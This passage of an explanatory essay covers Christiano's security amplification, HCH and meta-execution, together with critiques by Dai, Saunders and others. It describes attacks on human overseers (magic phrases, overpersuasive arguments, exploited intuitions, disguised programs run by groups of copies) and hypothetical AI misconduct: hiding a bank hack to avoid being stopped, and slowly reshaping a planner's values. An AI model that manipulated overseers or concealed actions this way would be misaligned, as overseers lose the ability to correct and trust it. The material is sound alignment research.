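Christiano tests the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In the simplest, the planner fails badly whenever she reads the magic phrase "not playing solitaire". She doesn't know this, so she can't list the phrase as something to avoid. A more capable group might eventually discover it, but Christiano doesn't count that as a solution, because the method has to protect weak agents too and work against attackers who are better at finding weaknesses than the defenders are.

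If a document contains the phrase, one copy reads "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", and nothing happens. But a copy could still put the words together herself. Christiano considers a harder version in which just thinking of the phrase makes a copy fail. A copy who saw the letters one by one might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest, and fail. An attacker could also leave the phrase out of the document and write something that leads the copies to say it to one another, such as a story about a man who has just put away his cards.

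The copies can make this harder by choosing their words partly at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy restating an idea makes five choices of wording, each with four equally good options. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible versions, so an attack that needs one particular version succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If three copies restate the idea independently, and the process stays safe as long as at least two are unaffected, the attack succeeds about three times in a million.

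A long computation needs both randomization and reliability amplification. If single copies make a thousand such restatements, the phrase will turn up at least once about 62% of the time. If three copies vote on each restatement, the chance that any of the thousand votes goes wrong is about 0.3%. Randomization makes an attack that would work every time succeed only occasionally, and reliability amplification then makes the remaining failures much rarer.

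These figures are optimistic, because some ways of saying a thing are much more natural than others. A copy who wants to report that a man has stopped his card game may say "not playing solitaire" far more often than once in a thousand times. She could choose odd wordings, but those may be less clear to the next copy. Christiano also concedes that the method can't protect an agent whose weakness is a common phrase like "one more". He thinks such an agent wasn't secure enough to start with.

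### Arguments that persuade too well

Splitting up sentences does little to protect against a bad argument, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano assumes that the starting agent handles arguments from other people fairly well, and that its beliefs usually become more accurate when it hears them. He worries that arguments from something much more intelligent might persuade the agent of almost anything.

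The copies would have to judge the argument without reading it in full. One of them might receive the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where each letter is a pointer to part of the argument, and decide what she needs to know about those parts. Christiano believes people can find procedures that are at least slightly abstract in this way and more accurate than their immediate reactions. He thinks researchers could settle this empirically without waiting for powerful AI.

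He explains when an argument is unreasonably persuasive by starting from a case where persuasion is clearly fine. Suppose someone reliably tells the planner that she will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, and then believe the tunnel is worth building. She could reasonably believe this before hearing the argument. Her evaluation is incorrect if, once she fully understood how it had worked, she would not think she should have been persuaded.

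This suggests that an overseer could check her reasoning by rereading it in abstract form. Suppose a construction firm's AI is trying to sell a planner a tunnel. It tells her about ten cities where tunnels opened on time and transformed a district, and she finds the case overwhelming. She then reads a short record of her reasoning: "I concluded that [x] is likely because [a] happened in ten cities, and the seller chose the cities." Without the vivid stories, she can see that she should have asked about the cities the seller left out.

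If the record still convinces her but the conclusion is wrong, the error may be in a single step. A copy may have answered that one claim followed from another only because that small piece was itself unreasonably persuasive. Christiano hopes that another round of amplification can split such a step into smaller parts, just as it splits a sentence into words.

The other, more troubling possibility is that the record itself misled her. If R(a) is the record of how she evaluated argument a, she can evaluate that record too, producing R(R(a)), and so on. A sufficiently clever argument might convince her at every level. Christiano calls this a kind of fixed point, because another round of review doesn't change her verdict.

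A fixed point would cap security. Suppose an attack takes one day at first and twice as long after each round, but an attacker can find an argument of this kind in 1,000 days. After about ten rounds, adding more would not help, because an attack would still take at most 1,000 days.

Christiano finds it hard to think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He also suspects that an argument that survives every level of review may be convincing for reasons the person endorses, in which case it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

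A small example isn't hard to construct, though. Suppose the planner believes that after five late projects in a row, an on-time one is due. A contractor whose last five projects were late argues that its next will therefore be on time. She records that she expected success because of the five delays. That reasoning seems sensible to her when she checks the record, and so does the record of that check. Every copy of her shares the mistaken belief, so more levels of the same review don't expose it.

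A copy might catch the mistake with a different question, such as why earlier delays would make a later one less likely, because she would find that she has no answer. The example shows that the form of the review matters as well as the number of levels. It leaves open whether any plain mistake could survive every question the planner could ask. An argument that changed her standards for judging arguments might survive more of these questions, since she would review it by the new standards.

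### Broken intuitions

Some judgements can't be broken down. A person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds but be unable to explain how they reached the answer. Most such intuitions may be sound, but a few could be very unreliable, and an attacker could build a case that depends on one of them. Christiano mentions a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally.

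His remedies all concern how the copies handle an intuition. Suppose a bus company defends a nearly empty route with a story about a boy who had to walk home in the dark after an earlier service cut and was hit by a car. A copy who hears the story says at once that the city must never close the route. Other copies can hear versions in which the boy is a nurse or a pensioner, the accident is a robbery, or the route runs through another district. If the answer depends on the boy, the group learns that it was reacting to a detail.

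A copy who sees only a description of the case can also look for reasons to distrust the reaction, such as the company's having chosen the story. Christiano suggests that the group should treat even a very strong reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment makes an agent feel that something is extraordinarily important, the group learns that the thought experiment has this effect and can weigh that against everything else it knows.

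These checks should usually catch an intuition that goes wrong only in certain cases, because most of the varied versions will fall outside those cases. But they won't reveal an intuition that is always wrong, since every version will produce the same mistaken answer. Christiano's response is much the same as for the fixed point. If a reaction passes all the tests, he isn't sure why anyone would call it a vulnerability, though he adds that people shouldn't necessarily be comfortable with that.

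### Where the protection stops

Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that a model inherits from the human. Training can add others, such as vulnerability to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. Some models may also be unable to represent a secure policy, no matter how good their training examples are. Christiano leaves both problems to other methods.

Security amplification also does not protect an overseer from the agent she is training. In distillation, the slow group has to supervise a fast new model, and if the model can fool the group, the next round starts from a bad model. Christiano therefore says that engineers first need "informed oversight", in which the overseer understands the agent well enough to judge what it is doing. The photograph of the children exploited the kind of weakness that security amplification is meant to remove, but it did so during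 training, when the planner would still need some other defence. Christiano hopes that engineers who get through several rounds will end up with a model secure enough to score the results of a very wide search, such as one over millions of transit plans.

A group of well-behaved copies can also behave badly as a whole. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the group is now pursuing a fixed description of what the user wants and may have stopped listening to the user. He thinks being sensible would not be enough to avoid this, and that the copies would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble.

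An attacker might produce bad behaviour of this sort on purpose. In *All of eric_langlois's Comments + Replies*, eric_langlois points out that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. Someone could submit a bid that is a disguised computer program. One copy would look up the next instruction, another would replace one pointer with another, and the group would run the attacker's program although no copy had read anything alarming. Because each copy sees so little, the group may also find it harder to notice what it is doing. Christiano awarded this criticism $3,000 in a contest for the best objections to his approach.

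The planner could also work through a program with pencil and paper, so being able to compute anything is not in itself a weakness. The danger is that the group might follow part of a document as instructions when it was supposed to examine it. This may be hard to rule out. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that turned out to be able to run arbitrary programs, describes such accidents as common in complex systems unless designers take great care, and as a frequent source of serious security problems.

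*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* criticizes the agenda more broadly for resting on arguments that its parts could plausibly work. Such arguments are hard to act on because they don't usually explain in detail why the parts would work. In the comments, one reader doubted that meta-execution would reach conclusions close enough to those of people deliberating in ideal conditions, or that anyone could gather enough evidence to be confident that it did. Christiano replied that it doesn't need to reach those conclusions, only to be competent and to leave people in control while they deliberate however they prefer. He didn't expect a formal proof of this either, but hoped for an argument from plausible assumptions supported by very good evidence.

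In 2016 he proposed some ways to gather evidence. People can play the part of the copies, so researchers could pick a simple idea, write documents designed to force it on the reader, and see whether the group makes good decisions without any member encountering the idea. His own experiments with meta-execution in a programming project had made him more optimistic that this could work, although he expected it to be hard to tell whether the procedure had improved security.

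Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work. The note doesn't explain why. One obstacle he discusses elsewhere is that people have some abilities they can't break into smaller steps, such as translating a French sentence by ear, and a group whose members never see a whole sentence would lose those abilities.

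## Can an overseer be made safe by limiting what it sees?

Breaking a bid into single words protects the planner only if the pieces become harmless before they become too small to break up further. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tries to state this condition exactly. He assumes that every query, meaning any text someone might put to an overseer as a question, has a level of complexity. A group answers a complex query by splitting it into simpler ones, but queries below a threshold, k⁰, are too simple to split. The simplest attack on a single overseer has complexity kᴬ. Christiano hopes that kᴬ > k⁰, so that the group can split queries until they are too simple to contain an attack.

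Suppose the simplest attack on the planner has complexity 30 and splitting stops at 20. Any bid that could corrupt her has a complexity of at least 30, so the copies split it until every piece is below 30 and too simple to corrupt them. If splitting stopped at 40, some copy might have to handle a piece of complexity 35 without splitting it, and that piece might be an attack.

### Measuring complexity by guessing

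Length would be a poor measure of complexity. The magic phrase "not playing solitaire" is only three words long, while a ten-page planning form that every city uses is harmless. Christiano instead measures how likely someone is to come up with a query without trying to do harm. He imagines picking one at random by any method that isn't actively evil. He might type random characters, ask about something that happened in his own life, or work down a hierarchy of possible questions with a coin toss at each branch. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, its complexity is

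k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A query that appears once in 1,024 draws has 10 bits of complexity, and one that appears once in 100 million draws has about 27.

Because the probabilities add up to one, at most 100 million queries can each have a probability of one in 100 million or more. The simple queries therefore form a finite set, which people could in principle list and check.

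Half the time, Christiano's process picks a query by drawing another query and then choosing one of the subqueries that would come up if a group answered it. This makes subqueries fairly likely to be picked, and the rest of the argument depends on that.

### When a piece is simpler than the whole

In Christiano's example, the subquery "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer, could come up while someone is working out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The random process could reach the subquery from either of these parent queries.

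Call the subquery Q′ and its possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that the group splits every parent into N subqueries. The process takes the roundabout method half the time, draws the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ from the N subqueries with probability 1/N. Adding up all the routes gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because the process can also produce Q′ in other ways.

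Q′ is simpler than a particular parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as Q makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the possible parents. In other words, someone who saw only the subquery would have at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing its parent. If N is 16, that chance is 1/32, or 1/2⁵, so each subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

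Suppose the planner's question about the tram tunnel has a complexity of 40 bits, and one of its 16 subqueries is "Does [x] cost more than [y]?" Many other questions, such as ones about flats or ships, could lead to the same subquery. If 1,024 equally likely questions could lead to it, their combined probability is 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the subquery has a complexity of at most 35 bits.

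Now suppose another subquery quotes the whole bid and asks whether it sounds honest. Only one parent could have produced this subquery, so the inequality allows it up to 45 bits. Splitting a question therefore doesn't guarantee that every piece is simpler than the original, because one piece can still contain everything that made the question unusual.

An attacker could try to exploit this with a peculiar argument that leads only to more questions about itself. Each subquery would then reveal its origin, and the complexity would not fall. Christiano suspects that a good splitting procedure would make the network of questions and subquestions a "small-set expander". This roughly means that any small collection of questions has many links to questions outside it, so an attacker would have no closed cluster to use.

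If the subqueries discard more than the minimum, security can grow quickly. Suppose each one discards 8 bits instead of 5, which makes it at least 3 bits simpler than its parent. If single copies can safely handle every query below 30 bits, a group of them can handle every query below 33, and a group of such groups every query below 36. Each round's three extra bits make an attack eight times harder to find, which is the kind of multiplication security amplification requires. Going from 27 bits to 100 would take about 25 rounds.

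Christiano gives two reasons why the situation may be better than the inequality implies. A simple subquery may be likely under the other methods of picking queries, regardless of its parents. And if the copies choose their subqueries partly at random, each subquery could have come from more parents, so it reveals less about which one produced it.

The measure also has to account for attackers who can choose among many attacks. A random process is about as likely to produce any one of a million different 47-bit attacks as it is to produce a single 27-bit attack. Christiano therefore extends the definition to a distribution η over queries, such as an attacker's random choice among those million. The distribution's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), which is 27 bits in this case. He interprets it as the amount of selection pressure needed to get such a query out of the random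 process.

### What remains unproved

Christiano says there is no way this is the right definition of complexity, and he expects people to find a better one. A better definition is one of five things the argument needs.

| What the argument needs | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| A procedure for splitting queries | Christiano has sketched meta-execution and worked through part of an example |
| A suitable measure of complexity | k(Q) is a placeholder |
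| Every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones | Unproved; it holds if each piece hides its parent well enough, but some queries may not split that way |
| Every query below k⁰ is safe | Unproved; Christiano finds it plausible and proposes a search to test it |
| A group behaves corrigibly if all its members do | Unproved, and false for some ways of splitting a task |

The last condition fails in Christiano's example of copies who end up pursuing a fixed description of the user's values. He also worries about a slower process, in which copies pass on some lines of reasoning more than others, perhaps because those are memorable or seem urgent. After a long computation, only these will remain, and some might steer the whole group towards a goal nobody chose. He thinks that applying security and reliability amplification to groups as well as individuals could probably solve this, but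 that researchers lack the tools to analyze it.

### Searching for attacks

The fourth condition is the easiest to test. Christiano suggests estimating kᴬ for a thoughtful researcher by brute force. A person who thinks of a random query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. His target is 100 million, which would take those ten people fifty years. But he expects a little deliberate selection to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would cut the time to between five years and three weeks.

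He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thinks developers could probably strengthen the overseer against any attack it did find. He feels "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. No search could settle this directly, because a computer model of the planner that checked a billion queries a second would need about 30 trillion years to get through 10³⁰.

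A search that finds no attacks still leaves some doubt. If a fraction p of random queries are attacks, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n participants in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. If 100 million random queries include no attacks, the upper limit for p is 3 in 100 million.

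That is about 25 bits of complexity. A clean search would therefore support the claim that attacks on the planner have a complexity of at least 25 bits, and the argument would hold if splitting could get every query below that level. This assumes that the testers drew their queries from µ, which is hard to do when µ only roughly describes how a person might pick questions.

A random search can also miss queries. If a query has a one in 100 million chance of being drawn, 100 million draws have a 37% chance of missing it. If there were 100 million equally likely queries, testers would need nearly two billion draws on average to see them all. Checking a complete list would be more reliable, which is one reason to restrict the overseer to a finite set of inputs.

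The medical guide adds that finding no side effects doesn't show that a treatment has none, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies here, because a tester who panics at a thought experiment will probably notice, but one who is convinced by a bad argument may record it as a good one and move on to the next query.

A rate of 3 in 100 million may also be too high for a system in heavy use, since a billion random queries would include about 30 attacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

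Not all users pick their queries at random, either. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had. If the planner's simplest attack has 25 bits, someone who can try 33 million queries has a good chance of finding an attack, however rare such queries are in ordinary traffic.

If the overseer is a model trained to imitate the planner, engineers can estimate how likely it is to fail on each query, as well as record whether it passes or fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this probability for harmful answers, even when the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about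 misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The method worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. Going from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10²². The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use, so it offers little protection against an attacker who uses queries from outside that distribution.

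Other methods use the model's internals. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which they consider too small for ordinary sampling. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, as a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. They tested it on models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was simply the model producing a particular word or symbol. That is a much simpler task than estimating how often a model of the planner would accept a corrupt bid, and nobody can apply the method to the planner herself.

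### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers

People who discuss iterated amplification often have different overseers in mind. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input. She can read as much of it as time allows, along with the full answers to any subquestions she delegates. A low-bandwidth overseer can only read queries and answers that belong to a finite set, though she can pass anything else to other copies of herself without looking at it.

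Saunders converts Christiano's two numbers into amounts of text and image to show how little such an overseer could see.

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for arbitrary words are easy to check. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10,000², or 10⁸, combinations, and seven allow 10²⁸. The same limits allow more words of typical English because it is more predictable, but Saunders's figures for it allow only about 2.6 bits per word, which seems low. At one bit per letter, a common rough estimate for English, the range would be about 5 to 18 words.

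In the size range where Christiano is confident, the planner could read a short phrase at a time. "The contractor is not paying bribes" has six words, so if every combination of words were allowed, a set that included it would have about 10²⁴ members, well into the range where he is unsure. The planner could still read the sentence if the set contained only common sentences and this was one of them.

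A low-bandwidth overseer is equivalent to a lookup table. Suppose the planner could receive any of 100 million inputs and starts each one with no memory of the others. Engineers could show her every input once, write down her answers, and use the list in her place. At 30 seconds each, this would take 500 years of working time, but the list would fit on a phone. If her answers vary, the list can hold several for each input, along with their probabilities.

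Saunders uses this equivalence to test the intuition that a huge group of sensible people could solve almost any problem together. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies of a fixed list could design a transit system should also doubt that a huge number of low-bandwidth planners could. The list has to contain every useful response in advance, so it needs a separate entry for a misspelled question that a person could usually work out.

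High-bandwidth oversight keeps more of what makes human judgement attractive. The system would approach problems roughly as people do, with common sense about human motives, and its solutions would be easier to understand. Developers could try some version of it now, without first settling difficult philosophical questions. But a planner who reads for an hour can come across an attack. If one copy in a million does, a group of ten million will almost certainly contain a corrupted copy, who may then write messages that corrupt others.

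Low-bandwidth oversight would require researchers to do much of the hard thinking in advance. They would have to find ways of splitting tasks that get the job done and keep the group corrigible, which would require a clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone has. They would also need an explicit method for answering philosophical questions, because no copy of the overseer would see enough of a question to rely on her own judgement. Saunders concludes that the AI would no longer learn to reason from humans, but would instead learn a method of reasoning that humans had worked out explicitly.

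Saunders warns against crediting amplification with the advantages of both kinds of overseer at once. Christiano's argument that the approach can be secure mostly concerns overseers who see almost nothing, so it offers less reassurance to someone who finds amplification plausible because they picture thoughtful people with time to read. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after separating the two kinds.

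High-bandwidth oversight may still be useful. Christiano thinks it might be possible to secure the final trained model in other ways even if the overseer is insecure. Saunders suggests that high-bandwidth oversight could be used for limited tasks over a limited period while researchers look for something better. And if large groups of people who can read whole pages cannot solve hard problems together, groups who can read only phrases will not be able to either.

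### Can limited overseers reason about anything?

Over many rounds, the planner loses abilities like translation and becomes what Christiano calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Whether the approach can still work then depends on her being universal, meaning that large enough groups of copies of her could become arbitrarily capable.

The overseer would not need to know everything at the start. A group that can no longer understand French can use a dictionary or ask a human translator. Christiano accepts losing particular knowledge as long as the group can still work out how to use outside information well. But outside information can also carry attacks, so the group would have to weigh the benefit of consulting someone against the risk. He hopes at least to separate this problem from the problem of training the AI.

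In a purely mathematical sense, a very small table of rules is enough to carry out any computation. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that a language model that has a limited view of its text and always gives the same output for the same input behaves exactly like a finite list of rules. They then constructed a universal list of 2,027 rules. Each rule depends on just two symbols from a long string, adds one or two symbols to the end, and deletes the first. They checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

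This system sees almost nothing at a time and people can check its behaviour completely, yet it can compute anything. But a complete check may be of little use, because the same 2,027 rules will run a program that plans bus routes or one that plans a fraud, and every step will be correct in both cases. The quality of the reasoning depends on the program, and in Christiano's scheme the program has to come from the planner's own responses.

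In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a model that can hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself and get back only the answers, much as in HCH. They proved that a computation of T steps can be split so that each copy needs only the original input plus working space proportional to log T. Doubling the length of the computation therefore adds only a fixed amount to what each copy must hold. However, the chain of copies may become enormously long.

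The proof concerns working space, though, and each copy still has to be able to read the input. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to solve logic puzzles by trying out possibilities and backtracking. It reached 95% accuracy on medium puzzles and 64% on puzzles harder than those it had trained on. The larger models they compared it with scored close to 50% on the harder puzzles, about chance. But the researchers gave every copy the entire puzzle, so if the input had been a bid from a dishonest contractor, every copy would have read all of it.

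Christiano looked for more direct evidence that a judge with a very narrow view can handle something complex. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. A debater might say it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then justify that by saying two lines met at 60 degrees, and so on until the disagreement came down to a single pixel, the only part of the image the judge could look at. Christiano came to believe that an honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the method works only when people can describe what distinguishes one image from another.

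*Universality and security amplification* describes the set of questions below k⁰ as a possible "core" for reasoning. If the impoverished overseer is universal, the group can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by using a table of her answers to those questions enough times. If people are universal at all, some core must exist, because it could contain every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. A small core would be far more useful because people could check it, but finding one seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. Christiano guesses that if amplification works, it has about a 50% chance of using a core that people understand and about a 50% chance of using a messy one learned from humans.

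He expects a core to contain the process by which people try to answer deep philosophical questions, not the answers themselves. This makes the task look more manageable, since nobody has to answer those questions first, but someone still has to write down a way of thinking that people mostly follow without being able to describe it.

Being able to carry out any computation may also not be enough to oversee a powerful AI. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defines a more demanding property, ascription universality, meant to capture what it means for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose an AI trained on the records of thousands of tunnels has detected signs that the city's tunnel will flood. A group of planners could in principle do any calculation and still miss those signs. If the group were universal in the stronger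 sense, its answers would reflect whatever the AI had worked out, so the AI would have no advantage over it. Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

A commenter on Saunders's post suggested that a group of high-bandwidth planners, who can read and think properly, could write the core for a low-bandwidth overseer that unaided people aren't clever enough to design. The planners would work on a single task for a limited time, so they would have fewer chances to meet an attack. Another commenter pointed out that if they did meet one, they might produce a core with the attack hidden inside, which could then corrupt the people who checked it.

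The reply was that a smaller group might be safe even if a larger one isn't. Suppose each copy has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. A group of 10²⁰ copies would contain about a hundred corrupted ones, while a group of 10¹⁵ would have only about a one in a thousand chance of containing even one. The plan would then work if 10¹⁵ copies were enough to write a good core.

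## What is lost when judgement is cut into small pieces?

Short phrases may keep attacks away from the planner, but they may also cut her off from knowledge that she has but can't put into words. Dai explores this side of his dilemma about large and small pieces in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*

### What a translator can't explain

Dai's example is translation. A bilingual person's brain has learned to translate between French and English from the many sentences she has met in both. She can use this ability only by translating actual sentences, and she can't inspect the rules her brain has learned.

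The French phrase *je vous en prie* translates word by word as roughly "I", "you", "of it" and "beg". A translator would write "you're welcome" if it follows a thank-you, or "after you" if someone says it at an open door. If four copies of her each get one word, none of them can use what she knows about the phrase.

Christiano accepts this loss in *Universality and security amplification*, but Dai then set him a harder test. If the planner translates better than any machine, could a group of her copies, each seeing only small inputs, at least match the best machine translator of 2018? Dai could see this working only if each copy acted as a single artificial neuron and ignored everything she knew about language.

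Christiano thought the copies could do better by working through meaning. They would ask what a phrase might mean, whether it is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and where similar phrases appear in a database. Other copies would then express the meaning in the second language. A copy can contribute common sense even when she sees very little. In one of Christiano's examples, a copy is asked to list facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and one of her answers is that young humans can't swim in the ocean. The request is short enough to be safe, and the answer draws on what any adult knows.

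Dai asked for a worked example and supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's sketch, the group tries every way of splitting the sentence in two, lists the plausible meanings of each half, and checks which combinations someone would be likely to say. This produces the obvious meaning, that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Dai also saw a second meaning, that undisciplined children in the class tended to be like this. Christiano wasn't sure the group could find it without searching a very large database or deliberately listing nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with the literal one.

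The work also grows quickly. Dai's sentence has twenty words, so it can be split in two at 19 places, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep splitting it until only single words remain. Reusing answers would help a lot, because the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, but each phrase can have several meanings, which multiplies the combinations again. The copies can apparently recover much of what a translator knows, but slowly, and least reliably where the meaning depends on a feel for how people talk.

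### Understanding a request

Dai worried less about French than about whether the same thing happens to a person's ability to help someone. Suppose the mayor asks a system made of copies of the planner to "do something about the 14 before school starts". The planner would know that the number 14 bus has been making children late, that the mayor wants a small fix, and that he expects a phone call before she changes the timetable. Copies who each see only one piece of the request might conclude that the 14 is a bus route, that doing something about a problem means getting rid of it, and that the deadline is September, and cancelling the route would fit all three answers.

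Dai has tried to describe how he helps someone. He builds a model of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the person's values and, above all, keeps the person in control. Much of this depends on knowledge and judgement that he can't spell out. He therefore expects that cutting the work into small pieces will produce an overseer who takes everything too literally. She may not realize it, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence has two meanings.

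The group could try to learn these skills from outside, by studying books and recordings or asking people questions. But the same dilemma applies to the people it asks. Someone who reads long questions from a powerful AI may be corrupted by them and teach the AI a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while someone who gets only short questions can't pass on what she knows. Dai also wondered what amplification would add, since if the copies do little more than follow literal instructions, engineers could train a model on the outside sources directly.

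### Mistake or disobedience?

Dai asked about an AI that is told to make some money and hacks undetectably into its user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that misunderstanding someone is a failure of competence and doesn't make an AI incorrigible. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise stop it, or if it cut back the usual ways of asking for correction. He thinks developers have a better chance of ruling out such behaviour than of ruling out misunderstandings, because it requires the AI to act against the user. He also expects a competent AI to avoid hacking banks, and doubts that one such mistake would take it out of the basin of attraction.

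Saunders classifies the same case differently. He distinguishes "intent corrigibility", which means not optimizing for bad outcomes, from "consequence corrigibility", which means being competent enough to produce outcomes that leave people in control. He counts the bank hack as a failure of intent corrigibility, because the AI optimized too hard for a rough model of the user's morals when it could have asked questions or chosen a more ordinary plan. In his example of a failure of consequence corrigibility, the user is happy for the AI to hack the bank as long as he stays out of jail, but the AI underestimates the police and the user ends up in jail.

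According to Saunders, overseers who see a lot may be competent but have the wrong intent, while those who see very little may have the right intent but lack competence. He wasn't sure that overseers anywhere in between would have enough of both.

Christiano's distinction works well for the mayor's bus. If the system cancels route 14 in good faith, parents will phone the mayor within a day, and he will tell the system to restore it. The system will comply, so the mistake is embarrassing but leaves him in charge.

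It works less well when nobody notices the mistake. A user who never finds out about the hack can't object to it, whatever the AI's reasons for leaving no trace. Corrigibility in Christiano's broad sense includes keeping people informed, but the AI still has to recognize what they would want to know. Likewise, the assistant that spent a year persuading the planner that only total travel time counts won't know there is a mistake to report if it can't tell this persuasion apart from ordinary moral learning.

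Other mistakes can't be undone. Dai described an AI that runs simulations of suffering beings because it hasn't realized that its user would object. Christiano called this a moral error by an AI that is still trying to do what its user wants. He listed similar errors, such as making a binding agreement with a competitor that people would eventually regret. zhukeepa, a commenter in the same discussion, said that even a well-meaning AI would make such mistakes by default.

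zhukeepa compared such an AI to a socially awkward friend who takes slips of paper with clever replies on a date and reads from them when he is stuck. It's easy to tell him to stop. It's much harder to explain what is wrong with it in a way that would also prevent all his other mistakes of the same type. If a group of assistants like him filtered the planner's judgement, zhukeepa would expect much of her unspoken understanding to get lost.

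Christiano answered that a system doesn't need fine judgement to know when to ask. It needs very little sophistication to notice that a permanent agreement is a big deal, even though judging which binding agreements are good may take an extraordinary amount. He thought well-meant actions quite rarely caused catastrophes, while zhukeepa seemed to think they did so very commonly, though neither had data.

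His answer is convincing for contracts, where the system can stop and ask before signing. Value corruption may have no such moment. Each of the assistant's conversations with the planner looked minor, so a rule to check before doing anything irreversible would not have stopped any of them.

These failures are no less important to Christiano's plan if they are called incompetence. The plan requires developers to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, find out whether this creates a basin of attraction, and make the system competent enough to be inside it. He agreed that Dai's concerns matter for the first and third of these, and probably most for the third. He hopes that skill at modelling users and noticing ambiguity will grow with amplification, and doesn't expect to find a small core of reasoning that is already good at both.

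Dai argued that until they do, the system will have to either refuse any request that requires understanding the user or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think this would necessarily make the system more dangerous than a human, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is.

Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection. Christiano also granted that even a core with all the properties he hopes for would not settle whether people can avoid value drift while they deliberate. He wants an AI that can discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its own limits.

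### Who supplies the good sense?

Saunders compares three versions of HCH that are safe for different reasons, if they are safe at all. He thinks it can be misleading to picture HCH as a large number of sensible people helping one another, as people who find HCH reassuring often do.

In the first version, Bob, who was hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, gets a question of reasonable length in ordinary language. He thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their answers. The system is supposed to be safe because Bob means well and thinks like a human, and because other people can read the messages. But Saunders finds it hard to trust that such a system would keep working as it grew. The workers might hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and Bob's good intentions wouldn't help him recognize one.

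The second version has no Bob, and Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions each should lead to, and simple computer code for combining the answers. The "human" in HCH is now a lookup table. Its safety depends on what Alice's team knows, what the team has proved about the system, and how well the system has done in tests.

In the third version, Bob follows a manual because the full table would be too long to write. Alice's team has written the manual to explain how to break questions down corrigibly, watched people like Bob use it, and studied the kinds of answers they give. Saunders compares Bob to a translator who can turn any ten-word English sentence into German, although nobody could list all the translations. The system includes a person again, but its safety still comes mostly from Alice's team.

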